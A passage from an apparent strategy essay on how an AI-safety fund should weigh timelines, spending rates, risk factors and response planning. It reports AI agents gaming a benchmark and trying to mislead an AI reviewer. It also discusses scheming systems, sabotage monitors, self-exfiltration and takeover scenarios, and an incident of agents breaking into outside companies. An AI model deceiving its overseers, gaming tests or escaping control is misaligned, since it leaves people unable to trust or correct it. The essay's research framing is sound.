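| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
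| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The multipliers reflect two arguments. Early scenarios are more neglected, because world leaders and many others will probably start working on the problem if they have time. They are also more tractable, because people already know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to matter.

The essay tests the weights on someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036 and have no effect after that. If they plan for transformative AI at the end of 2033, seven years of ordinary work exactly equals five years at 1.4 times the effect. With Greenblatt's shares, they lose the 15% before 2029 and gain 40% of the next 45%, or 18%, so the degree is worth taking. With the final weights, they lose 44% and gain only 17%, so the degree would have to double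 their effectiveness to be worth the delay. A virologist thinking of retraining for two years to work on loss of control faces much the same calculation.

The 44% depends heavily on multipliers that have little evidence behind them. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and may be "totally wrong", according to the essay. Multipliers of 2 and a half would put 32% of the weight before 2029. The columns also don't match, because Greenblatt's shares describe when people make decisions, while the multipliers describe when powerful AI arrives. If AI research became fully automated in 2028, many important decisions in that world might still come after 2029.

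The shares predate the November evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found a much larger speedup at Anthropic. If he responded by moving 15 points of importance from the last period to the first, the weight before 2029 would rise from 44% to 63%. But he might not, since faster progress in AI doesn't necessarily bring forward the decisions about how to use it.

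### Common errors

Planning for the median date can lead to the wrong grant. In the fund's first table, the median falls between 2029 and 2036, when the training grant removes 0.08 points and funding experienced researchers removes 0.06. A fund that planned only for that period would choose training, although training is worth less across all three periods combined. The median can also move quickly. Lifland's moved by about three years after one report, and a fund that followed it would have had to reverse its strategy almost immediately.

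It is also easy to count neglectedness twice. Suppose the staff expect other people to spend 10 million dollars on preventing coups if AI comes early and 60 million if it comes late. With logarithmic returns, the fund's 10 million would remove 0.30 points in the early case and 0.07 in the late case, so its leverage is 4.5 times as high in the early case, entirely because of neglectedness. If the staff then tripled the early figure because "short timelines are neglected", they would be counting neglectedness again and would get a factor of more than 13. The same mistake is possible with Cotton-Barratt's direct model, where $r$ already measures neglectedness, and with Forethought's thresholds if the estimate of how much risk someone can remove already allows for crowding.

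People also confuse the most likely scenario with the one in which their work matters most. Someone who expects AI research to become fully automated in the 2030s can still have good reason to prepare for this happening in 2028. Others might wrongly infer from this choice that the person thinks 2028 is likely, or the person might gradually come to believe it just because all their colleagues have made the same choice. Cotton-Barratt worried that people could take a large effort aimed at early scenarios as a sign that powerful AI is coming soon. If it then didn't come, they might stop listening to warnings about later scenarios.

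A project chosen for its leverage in one scenario should have some use in the others. *Quickly, There's No Time* rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and is equally critical of plans that assume the crucial events happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

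## Whether to leave distant risks to later workers

The fund could also keep its money and leave a distant danger to later workers. There will probably be more of them, they will probably know more, and they will have a closer view of the danger. But some work takes longer than the time they will have, and by then other people may have made choices that later workers can't undo.

### The case for waiting

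In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord described, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, how people see distant dangers less clearly than near ones. Cotton-Barratt later built this nearsightedness into his model. Ord's example is a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI wasn't the greatest risk, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that work on regulation was needed more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

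Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A community moving in the wrong direction saves more by changing course sooner, which Ord calls course setting. People who train early, and organisations that fix their management early, benefit for longer. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later. A movement's growth slows once it has reached everybody who is easily interested, though, and growing too fast can change its values or make it collapse.

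Ord therefore recommended that people first set a direction, train and recruit, and do most of the specialised research later. By this reasoning, the fund should usually prefer its training grant to its grant for experienced researchers. The grant for experienced researchers ranked higher in the earlier comparison only because the staff assigned a quarter of the probability to dates before 2029.

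Ord based the timetable on forecasts from the time, citing a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He suggested about a decade of preparation, then more direct work in the following decades. That decade ended in 2024, so direct work would be due by now even if forecasts had not changed, and many now give much earlier dates. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work between them.

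### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculate what share of its capital a hypothetical funder should spend each year if it controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. The funder spends some of the money on safety research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the community is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder looks for the spending schedule that maximises

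$$\int p(t)\,s(t)\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability density for AGI arriving at time $t$ and $s(t)$ is the chance of success if it arrives then. A discount rate allows for other catastrophes that might come first.

The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year.

| Difficulty of success | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
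| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

The S-shaped curve probably explains the bottom row. When success is hard, a little preparation achieves almost nothing, so a funder with decades left does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder with eight years can't wait for its investments to grow, so it has to spend fastest.

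Every spending rate in the table is above the community's actual rate, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% at most. But the inputs are their own guesses, and they admit that the model handles other people's research poorly, which matters most if AGI is far away. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year even if AGI is close, and its author says the model isn't correct. The two models differ sevenfold for short timelines, so neither figure is very reliable, but in both the best spending rate is higher if AGI comes sooner.

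These rates apply to a whole community. Cook and Corlouer assumed a total of $4 billion, of which the fund's $10 million would be 0.25%. If the fund spent everything this year, it would raise a community spending rate from 3% to 3.25%. So if the community is spending too slowly, the fund doesn't need to spread its own money over many years. It might still wait a year to learn something that would change its choice of grant.

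### Work that cannot wait

Some projects have stages that people must finish in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth is in place, however many of them there are. Ord calls this serial depth. He was less certain of it than of the other effects he described, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Such a delay mattered little in 2014, when he expected to have 25 to 35 years, but it could be decisive for a funder who thinks that AI may take over AI research in 2027 or 2028.

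A decision can also become hard to reverse before the danger arrives. For example, lawyers could draft military procurement rules to prevent a coup just as well in 2032, but by then the army may have bought all its AI systems from one supplier and trained its soldiers on them. The rules therefore need to be ready before the first large purchase, even if a coup is ten years away.

Later workers may also fail to appear. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation among the philanthropies crucial to funding work on AI risk, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt the following month. Even if funding holds up, a field that everyone leaves for later will have nobody to train new researchers. Ord accepts some early research for this reason, since it can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics, and give a movement something concrete to raise money for.

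Some funders hope to get a warning shortly before AGI arrives and then spend their reserves quickly. In Cook and Corlouer's model, being able to spend 10% of the money in a final six months raised the chance of success by 36% in relative terms, and being able to spend 20% over a final year raised it by 56%. But the best rate of spending before the warning also went up. The prospect of a warning is therefore a reason to prepare an emergency plan but, in this model, not a reason to spend less now.

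### If every century is dangerous

So far the fund has assumed that preventing a catastrophe this century is extremely valuable because it saves the whole future. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) by extending a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. His later paper, *High risk, low reward*, gives the full argument.

Suppose that each century is worth $v$ if humanity survives it, and that the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the future is worth

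$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20% per century, the entire future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

If every century carries the same risk $r$ and is worth $v$, surviving this century is worth $v/r$, counting this century and everything after it. An intervention that removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by $fr$. The gain is $fr \times v/r = fv$, which doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk, which is half a century's value. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century's value, because the next century is just as dangerous.

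The fund's three invented risks add up to about a 16% chance of catastrophe this century, and its best grant improved the chance of survival by 0.26 percentage points. If the risk stays at 16% in every later century, the grant is worth 0.0026/0.16, or 1.6% of a century. That is still a great deal for 10 million dollars, but no longer enough to outweigh every other good cause.

Lasting reductions in risk are worth more in this model. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century is worth 0.56 centuries, compared with 0.1 for cutting it in only one century. If Thorstad is right, people worried about extinction should prefer measures that later workers can maintain, such as durable institutions.

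### What the dangerous-period reply must assume

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a low level and stay there. Thorstad agrees that such a fall could restore the enormous value of preventing extinction. The next table gives his figures, in centuries, for the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
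|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

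Thorstad doubts both assumptions. People who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology, and there will be more of it later. Greater international unity would help, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so merging their interests would make extinction at most about 20 times as important to whoever decides. He considers this far too little to produce the required fall in risk.

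He leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, relies partly on this argument. It distinguishes risks that recur every year, such as nuclear war, from the risk of a single transition. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, or if such AI turns out to be impossible, that risk may not come back. A benevolent AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals might also remove the other risks. The essay gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-run survival.

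Even a small chance that the danger ends with this century considerably raises the value of the fund's best grant. If risk stays at 16% per century forever, the grant is worth 0.016 centuries, the original estimate. If risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, the grant is worth 2.6 centuries. With a 5% chance of that fall and a 95% chance that risk stays at 16%, the grant is worth about 0.145 centuries, nine times the original estimate. With a 0.5% chance of the fall, it is worth less than twice the original estimate. A reader of the essay asked why the chance should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, and the author could offer only personal judgement.

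Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a reason to doubt that surviving the transition would end the danger. He thinks the basic problem is the power superintelligence gives people, which makes dangerous technologies easier to create. A perfectly obedient AI could still help someone make a weapon, so a world with aligned AI might have to survive that risk year after year.

If most of the danger lies in one transition, somebody has to finish the work before it, so the later workers can only be people or AI systems in the years just before. If the danger recurs, every generation will have its own work to do, and helping the next one do it well is worth more than it would be with a single transition.

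### The next AI systems and superhuman ones

If the fund accepts that the transition matters, it still has to decide whether to study the AI systems companies will build in the next year or two, or to prepare for systems far more capable than people.

People who favour working on near-term systems can test their ideas on something that exists. They expect to leave superhuman systems to later researchers, many of whom will be AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how this could work. People first build AI agents that can carry out alignment experiments, and check that the agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents help to align a slightly more capable generation, which helps with the next one. People hand over the main responsibility to the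 agents once they are better than humans at every relevant task.

Under a plan to hand the research over to AI systems, today's researchers can leave much of the problem unfinished. They only have to make the first generation of those systems trustworthy and competent enough to continue the work. Those systems could do far more research than the people who handed it over, and people could study them for signs of misalignment before anything more capable exists.

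The opposing view is that a method that fails on superhuman systems misses the main danger. Bowkis and colleagues observe that people can test alignment methods reliably only on AI that is weaker than humans. Misalignment in such systems is often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or take obviously deceptive actions, but a more capable system might do neither. *The Problem* adds that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, partly because giving an AI ten times the computing power can require little more than connecting ten times as many chips. If that is right, the period in which human-level AI researchers could help might last only months.

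The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside have criticised reasoning only about the limiting case, an AI system of unlimited ability. Every safeguard fails against a strong enough imagined opponent, so someone who reasons this way would judge a monitor that catches 90% of sabotage attempts by next year's systems to be no better than one that catches none, even though the first could make the next generation of systems much safer. AI systems will also pass through intermediate levels of ability, and a failure at one of those levels could be catastrophic.

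Both sides can accept this and still disagree about how much early success carries over. The answer depends on how long AI will remain near human level, whether methods keep working as ability grows, and whether people can tell good AI research from bad. There is now some experimental evidence on the last question.

### Two experiments with AI researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, received its scores and tried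 again. The scores came from three to five public tests per problem, and the researchers held back a further test that the agents never saw.

The leading method improved the model on that hidden test for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, after up to eight hours' work on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

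The comparison favored the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also didn't solve the problems. In some repeat runs on flattery, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score, though in eight they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans.

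Another part of the study resembles the handover plan more closely. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on that same kind of audit, which covered only the ten known problems.

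Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research tasks that had no score to improve. They gave the agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed from what a model expects. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would when reviewing for a conference.

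They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had made poor research decisions. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When their own AI reviewers kept advising rejection, the agents added caveats instead of reconsidering the approach. Another run on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in nearly all the same ways.

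Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. The result describes mid-2026 and may not last, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. Still, both studies relied mainly on the same model, so the contrast between their results suggests that the type of task matters a great deal. The agents did well when somebody had already defined success and could measure it, but badly when they had to judge for themselves what would answer the question.

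### What to hand over and what to keep

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AI researcher at about 4 dollars an hour, excluding the computing for its experiments, and paid their human researchers 150 dollars an hour. At those rates, the fund's 10 million dollars would buy about 67,000 human hours or 2.5 million AI hours. If the fund paid people to search for training methods that improve scores on existing tests, it would probably be paying for work that AI can already do much more cheaply.

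Agents have nothing to optimise until somebody decides what to measure, and Chen and colleagues expect humans to choose or build the tests. They also warn that some failures have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, and that others may appear only in tasks that last for days.

Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about research whose quality people can't judge reliably. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Errors in different papers may also be related. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and that each would miss a scheming system half the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. If all ten depend on the same false assumption, they will all miss it half the time, and the other nine papers add no evidence. AIs with the same training are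 especially likely to share assumptions.

In most sciences, later work eventually corrects research mistakes. In AI safety research, the correction might come only after a company has deployed a dangerous system. This makes methods for checking research done by AI a poor choice to leave for later, since people will need them when they hand research over to AI. It also weakens the idea that AI can finish whatever humans leave undone, because even if it did, people would need a way to know.

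### Present harms and distant risks

Some critics would prefer to leave distant risks to later workers and deal with the harm that AI is doing now. Their case has force. A grant made in 2035 won't help someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam this year, while at least some kinds of work on a risk in 2045 can wait. Funders can also see whether work on a present harm succeeds, and such work is hardly affected by what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will help with a distant risk.

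The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the distant danger altogether. He blames present harms on reckless experiments by companies pursuing superintelligence, and wants them to make useful products and follow common-sense safety procedures in their research. People who fear superintelligence also want better safety procedures, so they can work with Newport on those even though he thinks their fear is groundless.

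Much technical work addresses both current harms and distant risks. Several of the ten problems that Chen and colleagues studied already affect ordinary users, including invented facts, social bias and leaks of private information. Others, such as deception and power seeking, would matter most in highly capable systems. Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page to take control of an AI agent, protect people's data today. They could also protect the agents that later do safety research.

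Some work helps with only present harms or only distant risks. Compensating fraud victims does nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and theoretical work on supervising superhuman systems may help nobody this decade. A funder who describes every grant as serving both aims should estimate the benefit to each separately. If a bias test is worth funding only because it might someday reveal a scheming system, funding a direct test for scheming would probably be more useful.

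### Questions that show whether a task can wait

The fund can ask the following about each task.

- **How long does the task take, and when is the earliest date that people might need the result?** If the work takes two years and nobody will need the result for five, it can wait for up to three.
- **Would more workers finish it sooner?** A later crowd can search through thousands of training methods in a week. It can't compress a three-year study of how people's trust in AI changes.
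- **Will anyone make a choice in the meantime that is hard to undo?** For military procurement rules, the date of the purchase matters more than the date of the possible coup.
- **What will people learn by waiting?** A project designed around the details of one company's current model may be obsolete in a year. A delay that brings no new information has only a financial benefit.
- **Who will do it later, and who will pay them?** "The field will have grown" is a weak answer if every funder is relying on the others to make it grow.
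- **If AI is to do the work, how will people check it?** A task with a trustworthy test is a good candidate for handing over. If the test doesn't exist yet, building it is the task to fund now.

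## Acting on shared causes, response and recovery

Most of the grants the fund has compared so far would lower a single risk. The fund could instead pay for work on a risk factor, such as the race between developers. It could also help people detect and stop a disaster while it is small, or recover from one that nobody stopped. Such work might help against risks nobody has thought of yet, but it is harder to tell afterwards whether it saved anyone.

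### Risk factors in *The Precipice*

Most lists of existential risks sort them by cause, such as asteroids or pandemics. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord adds a second way of dividing them, which he borrowed from public health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease estimate how much ill health comes from cancer or heart attacks. They also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking, though not itself a disease, contributes to many diseases.

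Ord guesses that ruling out war between great powers this century might reduce total existential risk by as much as a tenth. He puts the total at about one in six, so a tenth of it is roughly 1.7 percentage points. By that estimate, great-power war could matter more than all natural risks combined, even if no war ever killed everyone directly. These figures are guesses, but a funder can compare them with estimates for particular risks because both use the same unit.

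The shares of risk attributed to different factors don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a war starts a race to build military AI, and the race leads to a fatal accident. Removing either the war or the race would have prevented the accident, so the accident counts fully toward each one's share. A funder can use the shares to compare factors, but can't add them to work out how much risk would remain if all the factors were removed.

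A disaster can also be a risk factor for the next one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so much traffic to this one that planes could no longer taxi and take off on separate routes, as they normally did. Similarly, humanity might survive either of two global catastrophes alone but not both in quick succession.

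### What a weaker race is worth

The value of working on a risk factor is its effect on each risk, added up, times the chance that the work changes the factor. If $p_i$ is the chance of catastrophe $i$ now, $p_i'$ is the chance after the change, and $q$ is the chance that the intervention brings the change about, the value is

$$q \sum_i (p_i - p_i').$$

The fund's staff guess what would happen to their three risks if the race between developers ended.

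| Risk | With the race | Without the race | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 7% | 3 |
| Biological attack | 4% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| AI-enabled coup | 3% | 2% | 1 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

Ending the race would remove 4.5 points, more than the whole danger from biological attacks, but 10 million dollars won't end it. Suppose the money would pay engineers to develop ways for rival companies to check how fast the others are training new models, so that each could slow down without having to trust that the others are doing the same. The staff guess there is a 50% chance that this would weaken the race by a tenth. If that reduces the harm by a tenth too, the project would remove 0.45 points if it works and 0.225 points on average.

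The best direct grant, on coups, removed 0.30 points, while the grants on biological attacks and loss of control removed 0.13 and 0.07. So the race project comes second, and would need a 67% chance of success to beat the grant on coups. Counting the chance of surviving all three risks narrows the gap slightly, to 0.21 points for the race project against 0.26 for the grant on coups, but doesn't change the order.

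The 0.225 figure is more fragile than the others. Two-thirds of it comes from the guess that the race adds three points to the risk of loss of control. If the race adds only one, the project is worth 0.125 points, about the same as the grant on biological attacks. The 50% is also high for a small fund trying to influence some of the richest companies in the world. At 10%, the project would be worth 0.045 points and would rank last.

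The assumption that harm falls in proportion as the race slows could overstate or understate the benefit of slowing it. If two of three leading companies agree to slow down, the third might take over their customers and staff, leaving the risk almost unchanged until all three agree. But a modest agreement might be enough to stop the most reckless releases, which may cause most of the danger.

### Prevention, response and resilience

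Shared causes are one place to intervene. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three others by following a disaster from its beginning to human extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all. Response keeps it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience lets humanity survive and recover from a global catastrophe. Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is

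$$p = c \times g \times e,$$

where $c$ is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, $g$ is the chance that it then gets past the response, and $e$ is the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Their scheme covers extinction only, but the multiplication also works for other permanent losses. The fund's 4% for biological attacks might be the product of a 50% chance that an attack causes a catastrophe this century, a 40% chance that the response then fails, and a 20% chance that humanity then never recovers. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk to 2%. Cutting one by ten percentage points lowers the risk by 0.8 points if it is the first, 1 point if it is the second and 2 points if it is the third. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times the money could halve each probability, instead of how many points it could take off.

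The argument for spreading effort across the layers is that each has diminishing returns. Suppose the first halving of any layer's failure rate costs $10 million, the second $20 million and the third $40 million. With $30 million, a government could cut the 4% to 1% by halving one layer's failure rate twice, or to 0.5% by halving the rates of all three layers once. With $70 million, it could reach 0.5% by halving one layer's rate three times, or about 0.13% by halving two layers' rates twice and the third's once.

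A budget of 10 million dollars buys only one halving, so the fund can't split it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large. That total should include everyone else's money, as it did in the choice between risks. If others have already paid for the cheap improvements in prevention, the fund should put its whole grant into response or resilience, because the world's spending will then be better spread.

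Some layers are also not worth funding. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so $g$ is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Money would do more good if spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies for afterwards.

### How the layers differ for the fund's risks

Of the fund's three risks, a biological attack offers the most chances to respond. An epidemic grows in many small steps, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call cascading. If cases double every four days, a health service that reacts 12 days earlier faces an eighth as many cases. For cascading risks, they recommend detecting the damage early, keeping plans and staff ready, and making sure the disaster itself can't disable the response. For example, a plan for a power cut shouldn't be stored only on a computer. Recovery is possible too, since a disease has to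 be carried to people and may never reach some isolated communities.

Their AI example is an agent that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering. They think it would probably grow in one or a few very large steps, leaving little opportunity to respond, although blocking even one step would achieve a lot. Resilience would also be weak because a hostile AI, unlike a virus, could anticipate where survivors would hide. For such a takeover, $e$ might be nearly 100%, like $g$ for the asteroid, and bunkers would be a poor use of money. A slower loss of control, in which AI systems spread through computer networks over months, would give responders more opportunities to act.

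A coup needn't kill anyone, so it falls outside the scheme, but it has similar layers. Prevention includes audits for secret loyalties, and response includes officials who refuse orders and courts that still function. Recovery means removing the regime later, which may be very difficult if its soldiers and police are machines.

A race can weaken every layer at once. Developers test less, governments and companies share fewer warnings, and people are less willing to spend money preparing for a disaster that may never happen. If the race raises each of the three failure rates by a fifth, it raises the final risk by about 73%, since $1.2^3$ is about 1.73. This is a good reason to take risk factors seriously even when each of their effects looks small. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether an extra dollar does more good when spent on particular risks, classes of risk or underlying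 factors.

### Preparing a response before a disaster

AI companies have concentrated on prevention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that their safety policies consist mainly of tests for dangerous abilities, conditions for release and limits on use. The policies provide much less for cases where prevention fails and companies, governments and cloud providers have to act together. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk, but thinks additional effort may do more good elsewhere. Even prevention that works 99% of the time would have a 63% chance of failing at least once over 100 independent occasions.

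In their July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack shows why one company's plan isn't enough, since OpenAI could stop its agents but only the victims could secure their own systems.

Mengesha argues that response is neglected because it is a public good. If one company pays for standby staff and slows its releases, everyone else benefits, so each company would rather another did it. Doubt about what others will do makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to avert a loss. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who would prefer to cooperate.

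Other fields have partly solved this by agreeing on procedures in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about what terms mean during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of critical infrastructure in each sector.

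Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down the same servers. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met might forfeit a bond.

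Nobody has tested the registry, so the case for it relies on analogy with the nuclear and health systems. Those systems grew over decades, often after disasters, and they deal with events that are easier to classify. A company could also file an excellent plan but have nobody on duty to carry it out. Drills would reveal that problem, and they seem a better place to start than a large archive of documents.

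Drills and shared plans are attractive for the fund because they could apply to all three risks. The risks total 17 percentage points, so a project that improved the response to each enough to lower it by 1% would remove 0.17 points, more than the direct grants on loss of control and biological attacks. To match the grant on coups, it would have to lower each risk by about 1.8%. These figures, like the others, are invented. A fast takeover might also leave no time to use any plan.

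Smaller failures can show whether a response works. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, recommends an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, with a common way of classifying causes. A near miss does little harm and may reveal the same broken procedure that a catastrophe would. Such a database would be less useful for dangers that aren't preceded by smaller incidents.

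### Asking specialists about intermediate goals

A fund that wants to work on shared causes needs to know which of them are worth changing. Max Räuker and Michael Aird asked specialists this question in Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). The survey defines an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, for example, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be an intermediate goal.

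A survey in October and November 2022 went to 229 people thought to know the field well, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, which other goals they would add, and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning a high-level plan by which humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with good long-term results. The plans matter because a goal such as slowing a race is valuable only if it fits some plan for what happens afterwards.

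The survey is now mostly of historical interest. The public announcement lists the questions, but the findings are in a separate folder, with a policy on how readers may share them. Respondents answered just before the release of ChatGPT, and a team member later commented that events since then had opened new opportunities for policy and that readers might notice odd omissions. The list of 53 goals may still help a fund find goals it has not considered.

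The 2025 Delphi study is more recent, but its panel rated dangers rather than goals, so it doesn't show which dangers an affordable project could change. Even a new survey of goals would mainly supply candidates. The fund would still have to work backwards from each final harm to identify the conditions necessary for it and which of those somebody could change.

### The calls to slow AI development

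In 2026, much of the discussion of shared causes was about deliberately slowing AI development. Slowing development and ending a race are separate goals, since companies could agree on a slower pace and still compete fiercely, or stop competing and continue at full speed.

Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives, and Willison (2026) put the total number of signers at 1,324 a few days later. The signers see a real risk that AI systems that do AI research will advance faster than people can understand or control. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers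 urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they want the ability to slow the research but are not asking anyone to slow it yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A rough early count found that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory had signed. Many others may have agreed without signing. The letter is good evidence that well-informed people inside the companies are worried about the speed of AI development, but not of what a typical employee thinks.

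The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked for more in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on all the leading laboratories to set up a joint pacing framework immediately and keep it in place until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation that includes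 speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### Risks that delay could lower or raise

The benefit of delay depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them would have taught researchers little. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This reasoning applies mainly to loss of control. It assumes companies would move people and computers to safety research, which a speed limit alone wouldn't make them do.

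Delay could reduce the risk of biological attacks if it gave governments time to improve disease surveillance and companies time to improve safeguards. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument more broadly, saying that the pace might have to change so that society has time to "harden" around new abilities. The extra time might also go into procurement rules and audits to guard against coups.

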